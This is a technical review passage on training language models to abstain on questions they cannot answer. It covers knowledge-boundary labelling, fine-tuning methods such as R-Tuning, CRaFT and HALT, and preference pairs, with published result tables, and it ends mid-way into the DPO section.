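To test whether prompting is enough, a developer can collect a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those users will ask, and try several wordings on half of them. The developer then scores each wording with the chosen L and checks the best one on the other half, because the best of twenty prompts will have a score that overstates its performance on the questions used to choose it. A prompt is enough if its score stays acceptable on the fresh questions, over-abstention is tolerable, and the developer can keep the wording fixed. Every new model version needs the same check, since a sentence that works for one model can make another abstain on almost every question.

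If no wording is good enough, the next option is a second question with a cut-off. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%, Moon found that 200 graded questions were enough to beat never answering, but 100 were too few. If the cut-off works well, that also shows the model has usable information about its own errors that the prompt didn't bring out. This makes training more promising, especially if a second call for every answer is too slow or expensive. Training is also the main option for developers who release a model's weights, because other people will write the prompts and may never mention abstention.

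## Finding the questions the model cannot answer

Before training, a developer needs to know which questions the model can already answer. *GRAIT* (2025) describes the procedure that most methods share. The developer asks the model every question in the training set and compares the replies with an answer key. Questions the model answers correctly count as known and keep their answers. The rest count as unknown, and the developer replaces their answers with "I don't know."

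These labels estimate the model's knowledge boundary, and they depend on how the developer samples, counts and grades the replies. *KARL* (2026) notes that the developer also has to repeat the probing for every new model. With 100,000 questions and ten replies to each, that means generating and grading a million replies.

### One reply or many

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each question once. This takes little compute, but *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one wrong reply doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. One correct reply also doesn't show whether the model would be right every time or only 60% of the time.

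Asking again helps only if the reply can change. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it should give the same reply each time. In sampling, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

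Suppose a question has three one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the second answer is correct, the model gives it in 30% of samples at the higher temperature, in 20% at the lower one, and never with greedy decoding. A developer whose users will see sampled replies should therefore label questions at the temperature used for those replies. If users will see greedy replies, the share of correct samples still shows how much probability the model puts on its answer, but not whether the greedy reply is right.

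### How many correct replies make a question "known"

A question that the model answers correctly in 3 of 10 samples counts as known if the rule requires at least one correct reply, but as unknown if it requires 50%. The share of correct replies estimates p, the model's chance of being correct, so the natural cut-off is the answer threshold. With L = 1, the developer should require at least half the replies to be correct, and with L = 3, at least 75%, which means 8 out of 10.

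Another problem with the "at least one" rule is that its result depends on the number of samples. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, ten samples will include a correct reply about 10% of the time, and 170 samples about 82% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues took 170 samples per question. Such a strict test of "unknown" makes sense for their purpose because they were looking for facts the model almost certainly lacked.

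Small samples also cause mistakes near the cut-off. A question with p = 0.6 should be marked unknown at L = 3, but with a single sampled reply it would be marked known 60% of the time. This falls to 17% with ten replies, if 8 must be correct, and to about 1% with fifty replies, if 38 must be correct.

*CalibraRL* includes a formula for this uncertainty. The formula starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the graded replies. After 3 correct replies and 7 wrong ones, the probability that p is below 0.5 is 89%. The method uses the formula to re-estimate p during reinforcement learning, but a developer could also use it beforehand to leave doubtful questions out of the training set.

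Another option is to use the estimate of p directly instead of turning it into a yes-or-no label. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that answer with the help of a search tool. It first estimates p with a version of the model that has had no abstention training, so that abstentions don't distort the count. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, where the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p. For the question with 3 correct replies out of 10, abstaining gives a reward of 0.7, while answering gives 0.3 on average.

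### How to match replies to the answer key

The simplest grader compares strings of text. Meng and colleagues ignore capitalization, extra spaces and surrounding punctuation, and accept any listed alias of the correct answer. They don't ignore articles, so "the Nile" doesn't match "Nile" unless the list includes both.

A language model can compare meanings instead. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) includes the prompt used for this. The prompt tells the grader, GPT-4o, to judge only whether the reply matches the key, even if the grader disagrees with the key, and not to solve the question itself. The grader may also answer "Uncertain", and a developer can drop those cases.

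### Labels without an answer key

Many sets of questions have no answer key. For these, Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant called R-Tuning-U, which takes ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and measures how much they disagree. The measure is **entropy**:

entropy = −Σ (share of replies giving an answer × natural logarithm of that share)

If seven replies give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the entropy is

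−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy of the replies is 0 when all ten agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Their entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three replies, so this method would correctly label the question unknown.

R-Tuning-U ranks the training questions by entropy and marks the upper half as unknown, regardless of how much the model knows. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, it can answer at least 30 of the 50 marked unknown. Even so, R-Tuning-U was generally better than the original R-Tuning at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, as measured by average precision.

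Entropy measures only disagreement among the model's answers, so it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. A model trained on many web pages with the same wrong date may give that date ten times out of ten. The entropy is then 0, and the question is counted as known. Confident errors are common. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B questions along with supporting documents, and many of its wrong answers had an average token probability above 0.8.

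An answer key catches these errors, but training may still fail to remove them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a model to abstain on errors that drew on its associations with the subject. The model then abstained on only 33% of new errors of that kind.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Plain entropy also treats different wordings of the same answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", as different answers. Ten differently worded sentences naming Paris would have the maximum entropy of 2.30, even though the model gave the same answer every time.

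**Semantic entropy** avoids this by sorting the replies into groups with the same meaning and calculating the entropy over the groups. Two replies belong in the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question. "He met a pie-man" and "He met a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox" go into separate groups, because the second implies the first but the first doesn't imply the second. Ten versions of the sentence about Paris form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0.

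In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) used this measure to label training data for Llama 3 8B. They took 2,000 training questions from each of several datasets on trivia, biomedicine and other subjects. For each question, the model generated one standard reply at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1. A larger Llama model sorted the ten into groups. If the semantic entropy was above a chosen cut-off, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the model's standard reply. This method needed no answer key for either the labels or the targets.

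They scored the results with a measure called accuracy-engagement distance. For N questions with C correct and W wrong answers,

distance = √((W² + (N − C)²) ÷ (2N²))

The distance is 0 for a perfect model, 1 for a model that gets everything wrong, and 0.71 for a model that never answers. If a model answers every question, the distance is its share of wrong answers. The table shows the average distances, where lower is better.

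| Test | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | No abstention training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets, full sentences | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Same datasets, short answers | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Other datasets, full sentences | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Other datasets, short answers | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

Semantic entropy did best in every row. Its lead over R-Tuning-U was widest for full sentences, where wording varies most, and almost disappeared for short answers.

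However, the improvement over the untrained model is modest. The paper's introduction cites a reduction of up to 30.1% in hallucination rates, but this is the drop in distance from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U, which made the model worse than no training, to 0.364 with Tjandra and colleagues' method. Compared with the untrained model, the distance fell by 4% for full sentences and 8% for short answers. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that the small scale of the training limited the results.

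The comparison with R-Tuning doesn't show that semantic entropy makes better labels than an answer key, because R-Tuning graded only one reply per question, while semantic entropy used ten. A fairer comparison would have graded all ten replies against the key. The semantic entropy method also needed some graded questions, because the researchers chose the entropy cut-off by testing nine values on them.

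That choice also assumed a low penalty for errors. With A abstentions, one more answer improves the distance if its chance of being correct exceeds W ÷ (2W + A), which is never more than 0.5. The measure therefore never penalizes errors more heavily than L = 1. A developer with L = 3 should use that penalty to choose the cut-off instead, and would probably get a lower cut-off and more abstention.

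### What model developers have disclosed

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a way to produce both the questions and the answer key automatically. Meta took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answered the question several times, compared each answer with the passage, and rated how informative each answer was. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote an abstention to use as the training target.

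The judge is given the passage, so its task is much easier than answering from memory. The rating for informativeness keeps vague replies from counting as failed attempts to answer. The questions suit the purpose because each fact was in the model's training text, so a wrong answer shows that the model didn't retain it or can't recall it. But the passage may be wrong. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data contain errors and contradictions, and it added a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where these are common. Meta doesn't give the number of samples, the share of wrong answers that counts as "consistently", or the effect of this step on the finished model.

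According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Microsoft's small model phi-4 would almost never admit ignorance without training to do so. Asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it made up a plausible name. To build the training data, Microsoft took existing trivia questions and ran the model several times on each to estimate its chance of being correct. The fine-tuning data paired questions the model usually got right with the correct answer, and questions it usually got wrong with an abstention written by GPT-4o. Microsoft also used the results of these runs to create pairs for preference optimization.

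GPT-4o also turned each question into one that nobody could answer, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an invented person, Edgar Greenwood, in a question about crossing the Atlantic. These questions were always paired with an abstention, so they needed no sampling, but they don't teach the model to notice gaps in its own knowledge.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, lists system prompts that invite the model to say "I don't know" if necessary. Such prompts can encourage a model to abstain, but they don't indicate which questions that particular model can answer.

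### How labels go wrong

**Grader errors** include accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. If the grader rejects correct answers, known questions get labeled "unknown" and the model learns to abstain too often. This does the most damage when the errors follow a pattern. For example, a string matcher that accepts "12 May 1970" but not "May 12, 1970" may teach the model to abstain on all dates. The trained model then abstains far more on one type of answer than on others, even though it gets most of those questions right when made to answer.

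If the grader accepts wrong answers, questions the model can't answer end up in the training set labeled as known. Training then reinforces the error if the target is the model's own reply, or teaches the model to state a fact it lacks if the target comes from the answer key, which is the habit abstention training is meant to break. Either way, the model keeps giving wrong answers to similar questions. Checking a hundred graded replies by hand, half marked correct and half marked wrong, should show whether the grader often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

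**Lucky guesses** matter most when there are few possible answers. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, so testing with one reply would mark a quarter of such questions as known. With ten replies, the "at least one" rule would mark 94% of them as known, and a 50% rule would mark 8%. On yes-or-no questions, even the 50% rule would mark 62% as known. The trained model will then abstain sensibly on open questions but keep guessing on multiple-choice ones. The solution is to use a higher cut-off for those formats or to reword the questions so that they don't list options.

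A model may know a fact but state it only when the question is worded a certain way. For example, it may fail to name the author of a book but succeed when the question includes the year of publication. Meng and colleagues warn that testing with a single prompt does not separate what a model knows from how well it follows instructions. If the labels come from one wording, the trained model may abstain on facts it can state under another. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using ten prompts. Some methods instead refine the labels with the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer.

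A developer can find out whether over-abstention comes from the labels or from the training by making the model answer the questions on which it abstained. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this in a second pass, with a system prompt that forbids abstention. One forced answer per question isn't enough, because it may be a lucky guess. Abstaining is a real loss only on questions that the model usually answers correctly. In *CalibraRL*, Llama 3 8B abstained on some questions of this kind, but also on many that it got wrong in most of its other attempts.

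The developer should run this check on both the training questions marked unknown and fresh ones. If the model often answers the training questions correctly, the labels were wrong. If it fails on those but correctly answers the fresh questions it had declined, the labels were sound and the model learned to abstain too broadly. Both problems can happen together, and Becker and colleagues found over-abstention in both their training data and the trained model's replies. The forced answers to the training questions should come from the original model, because fine-tuning can make a model forget facts, and labels that were correct may then no longer match what the model can answer.

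## Fine-tuning on questions relabelled "I don't know"

Once the questions are relabelled, a developer can train the model on them with supervised fine-tuning. Much of the work on this step builds on Zhang and colleagues' R-Tuning method or uses it as a baseline.

### Two ways to write the target

R-Tuning checks one reply per question against the answer key, then writes the training targets in one of two formats. The main format keeps the true answer to every question and appends "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The other keeps the answer only if the model was right, and otherwise replaces it with an abstention.

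The table shows both formats for two questions from the paper, assuming that the model knows where the airline Lion Air has its headquarters but not what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in.

| Format | Lion Air (model was right) | DuBridge (model was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Append | "Jakarta", then "I am sure" | "Physics", then "I am unsure" |
| Replace | "Jakarta" | "It is not known" |

The append format trains the model to answer every question and then rate its own certainty. It doesn't teach the model to withhold answers, so the developer still has to choose a cut-off below which the software hides the answer. The DuBridge example also trains the model to state a fact it doesn't know.

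The append format has another, less obvious weakness. In the training data, "I am unsure" follows an answer exactly when that answer differs from the one the model gave. In use, the answer is always the model's own, so a model that had learned to detect this difference would never add "I am unsure". To be useful, the model has to learn something else, such as which questions it tends to get wrong.

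The replace format teaches the model to choose between answering and abstaining, and doesn't train it to guess DuBridge's field. But the format discards the correct answers to unknown questions, and the trained model either answers or abstains, without giving a confidence that the developer could use to move the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues preferred the append format because of these drawbacks.

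### What the loss does and doesn't measure

Both formats use the standard loss for fine-tuning, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

The sum covers the T tokens of the answer and the statement of certainty, but not the question. A target token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model assigns it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the probability is 10%.

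This formula doesn't include L, the penalty for a wrong answer, so L can affect training only through the cut-off for "known", which determines the labels. The loss depends only on the probability of the target. If the target is "Jakarta", the loss is the same whether the model gives 30% of the probability to "Bangkok" or to "I don't know".

Mixed labels can cause over-abstention. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and 60 of them are labelled "I don't know". The loss is lowest when the model gives abstention a probability of 0.6 on each question. With greedy decoding, it then abstains on all 100, including the 40 it could have answered.

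### How much R-Tuning improves the model

Zhang and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA 3B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The in-domain test used new questions on the same subjects. The next table gives the average precision with the append format, then after ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 13B |
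|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.932 / 0.929 | 0.936 / 0.933 | 0.944 / 0.940 |
| MMLU | 0.250 / 0.242 | 0.591 / 0.582 | 0.689 / 0.519 |

Five of the six gains are smaller than 0.01. The exception is the 13B model on MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse there than it had with the 7B model, so part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets together, the 7B model's average over those five was the same with both methods, about 0.675. R-Tuning did much better on HotpotQA, which gives the model documents to reason over, and much worse on MMLU.

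The replace format allows a more direct comparison, because the three rates follow from the published accuracy and coverage.

| Test and model | Correct, ordinary | Wrong, ordinary | Correct, replace | Wrong, replace | Abstained, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 61% | 39% | 37% | 8% | 55% |
| ParaRel, 7B | 64% | 36% | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| ParaRel, 13B | 67% | 33% | 38% | 6% | 56% |
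| MMLU, 3B | 21% | 79% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| MMLU, 7B | 33% | 67% | 4% | 5% | 90% |
| MMLU, 13B | 43% | 57% | 24% | 18% | 57% |

On ParaRel, relabelling helps the 13B model avoid 28 errors per 100 questions, but the model also loses 28 correct answers. At L = 1, it scores 33 with either the replace format or ordinary fine-tuning. At L = 3, it scores 21 with the replace format and −34 with ordinary fine-tuning, so relabelling is clearly better for a developer who needs caution.

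### Targets that reflect partial knowledge

A single label treats a question the model gets right nine times out of ten the same as one it always gets right. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) tried to make the training targets better reflect how often the model is right. They sampled ten replies from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several ways of writing the targets.

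Their simplest version, Absolute, uses a correct reply as the target if at least one of the ten was correct, and an abstention otherwise. Confidence-Verb does the same but starts each answer with a phrase whose confidence matches the share of correct replies, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". Multisample turns all ten replies into training examples and replaces each wrong one with an abstention. A question with three correct replies appears three times with an answer and seven times with an abstention.

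The original model answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly. The middle column below gives the share of the questions that the original model got right on which the new version abstained. The last column gives the new version's abstention rate on the questions that neither model answered correctly.

| Method | Abstained where the original was right | Abstained where it would otherwise err |
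|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| Absolute | 9.9% | 47.7% |
| Confidence-Verb | 10.7% | 58.9% |
| Multisample | 15.9% | 67.7% |

All three training methods were better than the prompt at catching errors, and two also caused less over-abstention. Yang and colleagues credit the stronger results of Confidence-Verb and Multisample to the extra information about confidence. A simpler explanation for Multisample is its higher threshold for answering. Its targets make abstention the more frequent reply whenever fewer than half the samples are correct, so under greedy decoding its threshold is near 50%, compared with 10% for Absolute. A higher threshold alone would produce more abstention, both warranted and unwarranted. A fair test would compare Multisample with Absolute at a 50% threshold. Confidence-Verb has the same 10% threshold as Absolute, so its advantage is better evidence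 that finer targets help.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on the same questions with true answers, including the roughly 25% that the model could hardly have known. They then tested the models on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly. The control model's accuracy fell to 88%, while the versions trained to abstain stayed at about 96%. This is another reason to be wary of the append format, which also trains on true answers to unknown questions.

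### A stricter definition of "known"

By contrast, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used the strictest threshold, counting a TriviaQA question as known only if all ten sampled replies were correct. Llama 2 Chat 7B met this standard on 45% of the test questions. The training targets were one of the model's own correct replies for each known question and a fixed abstention for the rest. The table splits the results to show over-abstention.

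| Model | Source of labels | Correct | Wrong | Abstained, known | Abstained, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Own replies | 29% | 6% | 19% | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B | Own replies | 34% | 7% | 17% | 41% |
| Llama 2 70B | Own replies | 58% | 9% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 18% | 3% | 28% | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B | Baichuan2 7B | 9% | 2% | 36% | 53% |

The 7B model abstained on about 43% of the questions it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. These are the clearest cases of over-abstention, because ten correct answers to an open question are unlikely to be luck. The problem shrinks as models get larger, and the 70B model abstained on only about 16% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

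The last two rows are from a test of whether a model needs its own labels. With labels from Baichuan2, another model of the same size, Llama 2 7B gave fewer than a third as many correct answers as with its own. Baichuan2's labels included more abstentions, which explains part of the drop, but the number of needless abstentions also almost doubled.

Cheng and colleagues judge their models mainly by the sum of correct answers and abstentions on unknown questions, and report that this sum rises as the definition of "known" becomes stricter. The rise is partly due to how the measure counts abstentions. Under the strictest definition, abstaining on a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as a success, and a model that never answered would score 55%.

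They also found a way to adjust the model's caution without retraining it. They built one training set for each of ten cut-offs, put the cut-off in the prompt as a "confidence level", and trained a single model on all of them. It answered 27% of TriviaQA questions correctly, close to the 29% for the version with a fixed cut-off.

### A special token for abstention

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoided labelled questions altogether. They added a new token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most probable next token was wrong, part of the target moved from the correct token to [IDK]. The part that moved was

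λ = 0.5 × (1 − P(correct token) ÷ P(most probable token))

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.4 and "France" 0.2. Then λ is 0.25, and the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% [IDK]. If "France" is already the most probable token, λ is zero, and an extra term in the loss discourages [IDK]. The factor 0.5 ensures that [IDK] never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token.

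After training on a billion tokens, Mistral 7B still answered 52% of TriviaQA correctly, but its wrong answers fell from 48% to about 20%. On PopQA, correct answers fell from 36% to 21% and wrong ones from 65% to about 6%. A baseline sampled several replies to each question and answered only when most of them agreed in meaning. It gave about as many correct answers on both tests but more wrong ones, about 24% on TriviaQA and 9% on PopQA, and it needed the extra samples for every question.

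These are good results for a method that uses no questions in training. Software can also detect a single token far more reliably than a sentence whose wording may vary. The method seems to need a reasonably capable model, since two very small ones, with 70 and 160 million parameters, lost most of their correct answers. It also treats all failed predictions alike. The next word of a story is often hard to guess even when no fact is missing, so [IDK] must partly represent unpredictable wording. Cohen and colleagues tested the model on questions rewritten as sentences to complete, which suits a token learned from running text.

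### Cutting a long answer down to what the model knows

All of these methods train the model to either answer a whole question or decline it. If the model declines to write a biography or a mathematical solution, the reader loses the parts it would have gotten right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar et al., 2026) therefore edits the training responses.

The base model first writes a response, with four worked examples in its prompt. Another model splits the response into small pieces, such as single claims or steps, and Llama 3 405B compares each piece with a reference. In a biography, where one claim doesn't depend on another, HALT deletes the wrong claims. In mathematics, medicine and programming, it replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here".

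In one example, the question is what fraction of a rectangle is covered by a triangle with the same base and height. The most cautious training response works out the triangle's area, 20 square units, and then stops. The least cautious one continues to the answer, one half. The developer sets the level of caution by sampling five responses and choosing a more or a less accurate one to edit. Each level requires its own training run.

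Franzmeyer and colleagues used HALT to train Llama 3 70B on all four kinds of task at the most cautious setting. Of the pieces in its responses, 87% were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. The abstract reports that the model maintained 53% of the completeness of standard fine-tuning, but the full paper gives its absolute completeness as 25%, so its responses contain only about a quarter of what a full answer needs. For every 100 pieces in a full set of answers, the HALT model gives roughly 25 correct and 4 wrong, while the standard model gives roughly 47 correct and 45 wrong.

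Shorter responses have fewer chances to be wrong, so Franzmeyer and colleagues included a control that randomly removed pieces from the end of responses until their average length matched HALT's. They compared the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness. On medical questions with Llama 3 70B, the random cuts did as well as HALT (0.82 and 0.81). On biographies, HALT scored much higher (0.33 against 0.12). So the evidence that HALT removes the right pieces is strong for biographies but weak for medicine.

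HALT also avoids the problem that Becker and colleagues found with answers that go beyond the model's knowledge, because its training answers contain only claims that the model itself produced and that passed the check.

### Why relabelling causes over-abstention

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data.

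Zhu and colleagues call one problem static conflict. A model might know the capital of Kyrgyzstan but not the capital of Vanuatu. The two questions differ by one word and probably have very similar hidden states, yet one target is an answer and the other an abstention. If the model can't separate the questions, it learns a mixture of the two targets and may abstain on both. To measure the problem, for each question labelled unknown, they looked for a known question with an almost identical hidden state (cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.97), and they found many such pairs.

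Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, while the labels stay fixed. A question the model can't answer at first may become answerable during training, but its target is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Afterwards, the probability of the correct option had risen on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 50%.

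That figure overstates the problem, because it counts any increase, even from 10% to 11%. On TriviaQA, the same amount of training improved only about 12% of the initially weak questions. R-Tuning reports that LLaMA 13B got 42% of the ParaRel test questions right before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. So the model could learn to answer at least a quarter of the questions that its original replies would have marked as unknown. With the replace format, it never got above 38%.

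The remedy, CRaFT, has two stages. In the first, the developer measures how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. The developer judges certainty by how similar ten sampled replies are or, for multiple choice, by how concentrated the probabilities are. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and with certainty, and repeats both measurements. Comparing the results before and after shows which questions become easier through training alone.

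In the second stage, the developer discards unknown questions on which the copy did at least as well as the original, since their labels may become outdated. Of the remaining questions, the developer keeps the known ones with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. The resulting gap between the two groups reduces static conflict. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on this selection. The next table compares CRaFT with plain relabelling in-domain.

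| Model and test | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Relabelling | 45% | 40% | 16% | 5 | −74 |
| | CRaFT | 44% | 36% | 20% | 8 | −65 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Relabelling | 41% | 18% | 40% | 23 | −14 |
| | CRaFT | 39% | 13% | 49% | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Relabelling | 64% | 22% | 15% | 42 | −1 |
| | CRaFT | 53% | 10% | 37% | 44 | 25 |
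| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Relabelling | 45% | 13% | 41% | 32 | 6 |
| | CRaFT | 44% | 11% | 46% | 33 | 11 |

CRaFT scores higher than plain relabelling in all four tests, slightly at L = 1 and clearly at L = 3, because it makes fewer errors. Yet Zhu and colleagues designed it to reduce over-abstention, and in every test it abstains more and gives fewer correct answers. The two conflicts are still a plausible cause of over-abstention, but these results don't show that removing them fixes it.

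Their own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, hides this. It simplifies to

score = correct − wrong × (original correct ÷ original wrong)

This is the usual score with L set to the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. On MMLU, L is about 0.9 for Llama 2 7B and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. The better the original model, the more heavily the score penalizes errors, regardless of what users need.

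CRaFT's selection may also leave a gap in the training. It keeps the unknown questions with the lowest certainty, so it tends to drop those to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and users are least likely to notice these errors.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with outdated labels differently. After a round of ordinary relabelling, they calculated the loss for both the true answer and an abstention, and trained on whichever had the lower loss, so the target could change as the model improved. On ParaRel, this raised the 13B model's in-domain correct answers from 38% to about 43%, with almost no change in wrong answers. The 3B model instead abstained more often, and its correct answers fell from 37% to 24%.

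### The share of abstentions and the type of fine-tuning

The share of training targets that are abstentions varies widely between papers. It is about a quarter in Yang and colleagues' simplest version and four fifths in CRaFT. Zhang and colleagues used whatever share the labels produced. Cheng and colleagues found that the model abstains more as the share grows, but they changed the share by moving the cut-off for counting a question as "known", which also changed the labels.

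The share of abstentions among the training targets doesn't directly determine how often the model abstains. In Zhu and colleagues' MMLU runs with plain relabelling, 80% of the targets were abstentions, yet the trained models abstained on only about 15% of the test questions. A few examples can also have a large effect. When Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to their 8,000 trivia questions, abstention on MMLU questions that the original model had answered correctly rose from 4% to 45% with Multisample and from 1% to 5% with Confidence-Verb. A developer should therefore try several shares and choose between them by testing on fresh questions with the intended L.

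The other practical choice is how many weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights. For each weight matrix selected for adaptation, it trains two much smaller matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, so it needs much less memory.

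Full fine-tuning and LoRA can both teach abstention. Yang and colleagues used full fine-tuning. Franzmeyer and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 256, which took five to six hours on one data-centre GPU for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for multiple-choice questions and full fine-tuning for open ones, so their results don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the question type. None of these experiments shows which method is better for abstention, but LoRA takes less compute, which is a reason to try it first.

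### Signs of failure in the three rates

After training, the developer should compare the correct, wrong and abstention rates with those of the original model on the same fresh questions.

If the correct and wrong rates fall by the same proportion, the model is abstaining without regard to what it knows. With the replace format, the 3B model's correct and wrong rates on MMLU were both about 94% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Abstaining on nearly everything was reasonable in this case because the model's accuracy was no better than guessing among four options. The same pattern would be a serious failure in a model that answers half the questions correctly.

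When the wrong rate falls but the correct rate falls by almost as much, the model is probably abstaining too often. Another sign is an abstention rate well above the share of test questions labelled unknown. Cheng and colleagues' 7B model abstained on 65% of questions when only 55% were unknown, even by their strict standard. The developer can relax the cut-off for "known", reduce the share of abstentions in the training data or remove conflicting examples, and then check whether the correct rate recovers.

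If the wrong rate hardly changes after fine-tuning, the model is still guessing. After plain relabelling, Llama 2 7B abstained on 16% of MMLU questions and got almost half of the others wrong. For multiple choice, the first thing to check is whether questions the model guessed correctly were labelled as known in the training set.

Sometimes fine-tuning lowers the share of correct answers and raises the share of wrong ones. Abstention can't raise the share of wrong answers, so the training has probably damaged the model's knowledge. Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary TriviaQA answers without any relabelling. Correct answers fell from 67% to 55%, and wrong ones rose from 33% to 38%. Fewer passes through the data, a lower learning rate, or targets taken from the model's own correct replies may prevent this.

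## Training on preferences that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer

When a model is asked for Kalai's birthday, the best reply is the correct date, the second best is "I don't know" and the worst is a wrong date. Preference optimization can teach this order because each training pair ranks one reply above another, whereas fine-tuning can't because its loss depends only on the probability of a single target reply.

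### Building the pairs

In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sampled several replies to each question, graded them, and built one preference pair per question based on how many replies were correct.

| Question | Correct samples | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | All | Correct answer | Abstention |
| Borderline | Some | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
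| Unknown | None | Abstention | Wrong answer |

Borderline questions get the same kind of pair, with no abstention in it, whether the model answers them correctly once in ten attempts or nine times. Cheng and colleagues instead counted a question as unknown unless all ten samples were correct, so even a question the model gets right nine times gets a pair that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer.

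The order of the three replies is the same whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, so the ranking alone doesn't reflect the penalty L. A developer can account for L by moving the cut-off for "known", as in fine-tuning, or by weighting the pairs. Suppose the model is right with probability p on some question but can't tell which of its answers are right, and the developer pairs every sampled answer with an abstention. The answer is preferred in a share p of the pairs, and the abstention is preferred in the rest. If each pair that favors the abstention counts L times, the answer is ahead only when p > L × (1 − p), which is the same as p > L ÷ (1 + L), the answer threshold. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues weighted their pairs this way.

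A developer could also leave out borderline questions, whose labels are the least reliable. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Purging the Gray Zone*, using fine-tuning rather than preferences. They kept only questions that Qwen3-8B got right in all ten samples or in none. On TriviaQA, a combined score for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones rose slightly, from 75.0 to 76.2 out of 100.

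Similar pairs can teach abstention in other settings. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses pairs that rank abstention higher when the model lacks a tool it needs, and correct tool use higher when the tool is available. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies preference optimization to models that answer questions about images, to reduce the over-abstention often seen after fine-tuning.

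### The DPO loss

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains the model on the pairs without a separate model to score replies. For one pair, the loss is

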